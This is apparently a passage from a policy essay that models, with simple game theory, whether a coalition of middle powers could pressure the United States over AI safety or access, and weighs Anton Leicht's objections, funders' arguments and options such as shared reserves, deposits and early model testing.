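If every state is confident in the others, staying in the coalition is best for all of them. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to go off alone after a hare. But a state may leave only because it expects another to leave first.

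Let q be the chance that all four others hold. Without a side deal, a state should hold if:

10q − 3 > 0, so q > 0.3

If the four other states decide independently, each must be at least 74 per cent likely to hold for there to be a 30 per cent chance that all of them do, because 0.74⁴ is about 0.3. If Washington offers the state a side deal worth 4, that chance, q, must exceed 0.7, so each of the others must be about 91 per cent likely to hold.

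A side deal worth more than 7 to any member breaks the coalition, even if the members all trust each other. The United States needs to win over only one state, and it can pick the one that would accept the smallest offer. It might offer lower tariffs or early access to a new model, which could be worth 8 to a small country while requiring the United States to give up very little.

Some evidence suggests that governments would be tempted. When Washington cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026, Britain asked for an exemption for itself. The loss from retaliation could also be far more than 3 for states that depend on American troops as well as American software. Gideon Rachman's Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

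The coalition could recruit spare members so that it no longer needed everyone, but then every state would want to be the one that left. If four states were enough, the fifth could leave, avoid the retaliation and still benefit from safer models, gaining 10 instead of 7. This problem particularly affects safety demands because a repaired model is safer for everybody. By contrast, a coalition that wanted access could ask for it to go only to the states that had held firm.

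### What could hold the coalition together

Shared reserves would reduce the harm from retaliation. Brookings recommends joint stockpiles of advanced chips, computing work that can move between suppliers, and open-weight models as a fallback. If these measures cut each state's loss from 3 to 1, a side deal would have to be worth more than 9 to tempt a state away, and each of the others would need to be only about 56 per cent likely to hold firm. But stockpiled AI chips become outdated within a few years, so the coalition would have to keep buying new ones from the country the reserve was meant to protect against.

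Compensation would help if Washington concentrated its retaliation. Suppose it imposed the whole cost of 15 on one state, which would then lose 5 even if the demand succeeded. If each of the other four paid that state 3, all five would again end up with 7. The states would have to agree on this in advance, because once Washington had imposed the tariffs, the other four would be tempted to dispute how much they owed.

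Joint infrastructure could work as a deposit. Suppose each state contributes something worth 5 and forfeits it to the others if it leaves. A side deal would then have to be worth more than 12 to draw a state away. If one state leaves anyway, each of the other four gets 1.25 from its deposit, which reduces their loss from 3 to 1.75. Even a state that expected another member to leave would do better to stay and lose 1.75 than to leave and lose 5.

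Brookings proposes something similar for its own, less confrontational coalition. Members would lose access to subsidised computers, common models and one another's public contracts if they stopped contributing. A supermajority would make major decisions, so no single state could block them. A shared supercomputer, joint laboratory or testing institute could therefore help hold a coalition together even if the facility had no direct influence on developers.

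Shared infrastructure would discourage members from leaving the coalition only if they valued it and the others could take it away from a member that left. EuroHPC's supercomputers would be poorly suited to keeping their host countries in, since a host that left would still have the machine on its territory. Washington could also make the infrastructure less valuable by restricting the supply of American chips. Japan's Noetra, an industrial AI project that Brookings suggests as a starting point for cooperation, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

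Repeated threats would also weaken the coalition, because each one would give the United States another reason to find new suppliers. In an interview with Reed, Leicht argues that Washington has more leverage than its allies and an incentive to rebuild its own industry and cut them out. A credible coalition would therefore save its threat for something important.

### Leicht's case against seeking influence

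Anton Leicht thinks middle powers should not try to influence American AI development at all. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he tells the advocates and funders who work on severe risks from AI that they have treated middle powers mainly as a way to influence the United States and China, whether through European regulation, treaties or supply-chain threats. He has three objections.

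His first objection is that the strategy doesn't work. He expects the EU's AI Act to fail whenever it becomes truly burdensome, because developers can ask the US government for help. He also doubts that the Act's transparency rules add enough to California's SB 53 to justify the effort. He is even more pessimistic about international agreements. He sees no way the US would let other countries dictate its AI policy, and thinks most powerful decision-makers have not even heard of the campaign for "red lines" at the UN.

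Leicht takes one coercion proposal more seriously, though he rejects it. A paper by Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, describes middle powers threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Leicht praises the paper's honesty about what real pressure would take, but he thinks the plan leaves no way to back down and offers any member "great rewards for defection". The five-state game has the same weakness, even though its threat is much milder.

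Leicht also expects outside influence to weaken over time. Rules that use a market to influence foreign companies work best when they attract little attention, because officials can settle the details and companies can get used to complying before opposition grows. The EU's privacy law benefited from this, but AI is now too prominent, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules that bind American companies. Leicht does not expect a Democratic administration to welcome such rules either.

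The second objection is that the strategy discredits safety advocates. In the United States, opponents can portray safety rules as a European import. In middle powers, advocates seem to put a global mission ahead of their own country's interests. Leicht cites their reluctance to support European computing projects and frontier models. He agrees that such projects may be a bad investment, but says advocates opposed them because they might add another competitor to the race.

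Finally, a government that uses its bargaining power to influence foreign safety practices has less left to secure access to AI or protect its economy. The strategy also uses up some of the safety movement's limited money, staff and credibility.

Leicht would focus on helping middle powers cope with AI that they cannot control. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments have been slow to prepare, so he recommends investing in defences against misuse. Middle powers also face an economic danger. If AI moves income from workers to American developers, Washington can tax the developers and redistribute the money, but a foreign government may have no way to reach it. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that the race middle powers can win is to adapt frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

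He also sees a safety benefit in helping countries do well out of AI, because they would be less likely to feel so threatened by it that they try to halt its development by withholding chip supplies. He agrees that they have real leverage but thinks using it would be economic suicide. He leaves open the possibility that middle powers could influence development again if they first became strong by pursuing their own interests.

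Leicht is persuasive about coercion because he does not need to assume that governments are foolish or badly informed. A government can fully understand the danger and still take a good side deal. His claim about reputational harm is weaker. He gives no figure for how many American voters or officials have turned against safety rules because of foreign campaigns, and he concedes that the most damaging perception, that a movement is trying to bypass American voters, has not yet spread.

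He also gives little weight to influence that others accept voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic repaired safeguards after Britain's AISI broke them, and Britain did not lose chips or face tariffs as a result. If anything, the work made Britain a more useful partner. His objections therefore apply much better to a supply-chain threat than to a testing institute.

### The funders' reply

The Astralis Foundation argues for work that Leicht discourages, although he is one of its six advisers. It believes that AI is more likely to be safe and broadly beneficial if more democracies help shape it. It considers this urgent because it expects that within a decade, and possibly much sooner, developers will build systems that can automate AI research. Each generation of AI could then build the next one faster, and the balance of power could shift before other countries have time to respond.

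The foundation's call for proposals has separate headings for building leverage, using it to make AI safer, and helping the great powers coordinate. In it, the foundation argues that middle powers have already made AI development safer, citing the EU's AI Act, Britain's safety institute and the Singapore Consensus. These examples counter the claim that middle powers can do nothing, but none involved a threat to cut off supplies.

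The best reply to Leicht is probably that if AI soon makes the United States much more powerful, middle powers may never have more leverage than they do today. Waiting to become strong would then be a mistake. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of very advanced AI, makes this argument about a later stage of AI development, when middle powers could still demand a slowdown. It warns that their leverage will shrink the longer they wait, but recommends that they use it to gain access first.

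### Access or safety?

Most plans for building leverage prioritise access to AI. Chatham House advises countries with a specialised capability to trade it for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing power. In reply to Leicht's $500 billion laboratory plan, guywj's *The Future's Not Set* proposes a cheaper coalition, also aimed at access, built around Dutch machines, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. British Progress calls safety expertise Britain's main strategic leverage, yet it proposes securing access to AI as the government's mission.

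Governments have good reasons to want reliable access to frontier models. By late May 2026 a small group of American companies had a two-month head start with the most capable model, according to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that most countries without frontier models would, by default, bear all the risks of AI and get few of its benefits. A prime minister who won reliable access could point to hospitals and companies using it, while it would be harder to win votes by helping to prevent an accident in California.

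An example shows why pooling would not change this preference. Suppose a state can demand either access, which is worth 10 to it, or a safety change, which is worth 4 to it and 4 to each of 19 other countries. The safety change is worth 80 in total, but the state gets only 4 of that, so it asks for access. If five such states bargain together, access is worth 50 to the group and the safety change only 20. They would choose safety only if they gave enough weight to the other 15 countries, or if they expected an accident to harm them more.

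Bargaining for access could make AI more dangerous. Forethought suggests that middle powers should be prepared to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of to the United States if Washington denies them frontier models. A believable threat might keep the models available, but carrying it out would strengthen Chinese developers and could intensify the race. Forethought acknowledges that empowering middle powers could make competition more extreme, and that alerting them to the importance of AI could speed up its development.

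A successful access deal would also change a government's incentives. Once its hospitals and armed forces relied on Larkfield's newest model, a delay to the next one would hurt them as well as Larkfield. The government would have more reason to care about flaws in Larkfield's models but also to want new ones quickly.

Early access for testing would serve both aims. Five states could ask Washington to guarantee that their joint institute can examine new models before release. Such a guarantee would give their security services earlier warning of new dangers and give developers time to fix the problems testers found. Early testing would burden a developer much less than a long delay, and Washington already accepts such testing by Britain most of the time. The states would still need to agree on who could see the findings, because a member that received no warnings would have little reason to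 risk retaliation for the others.
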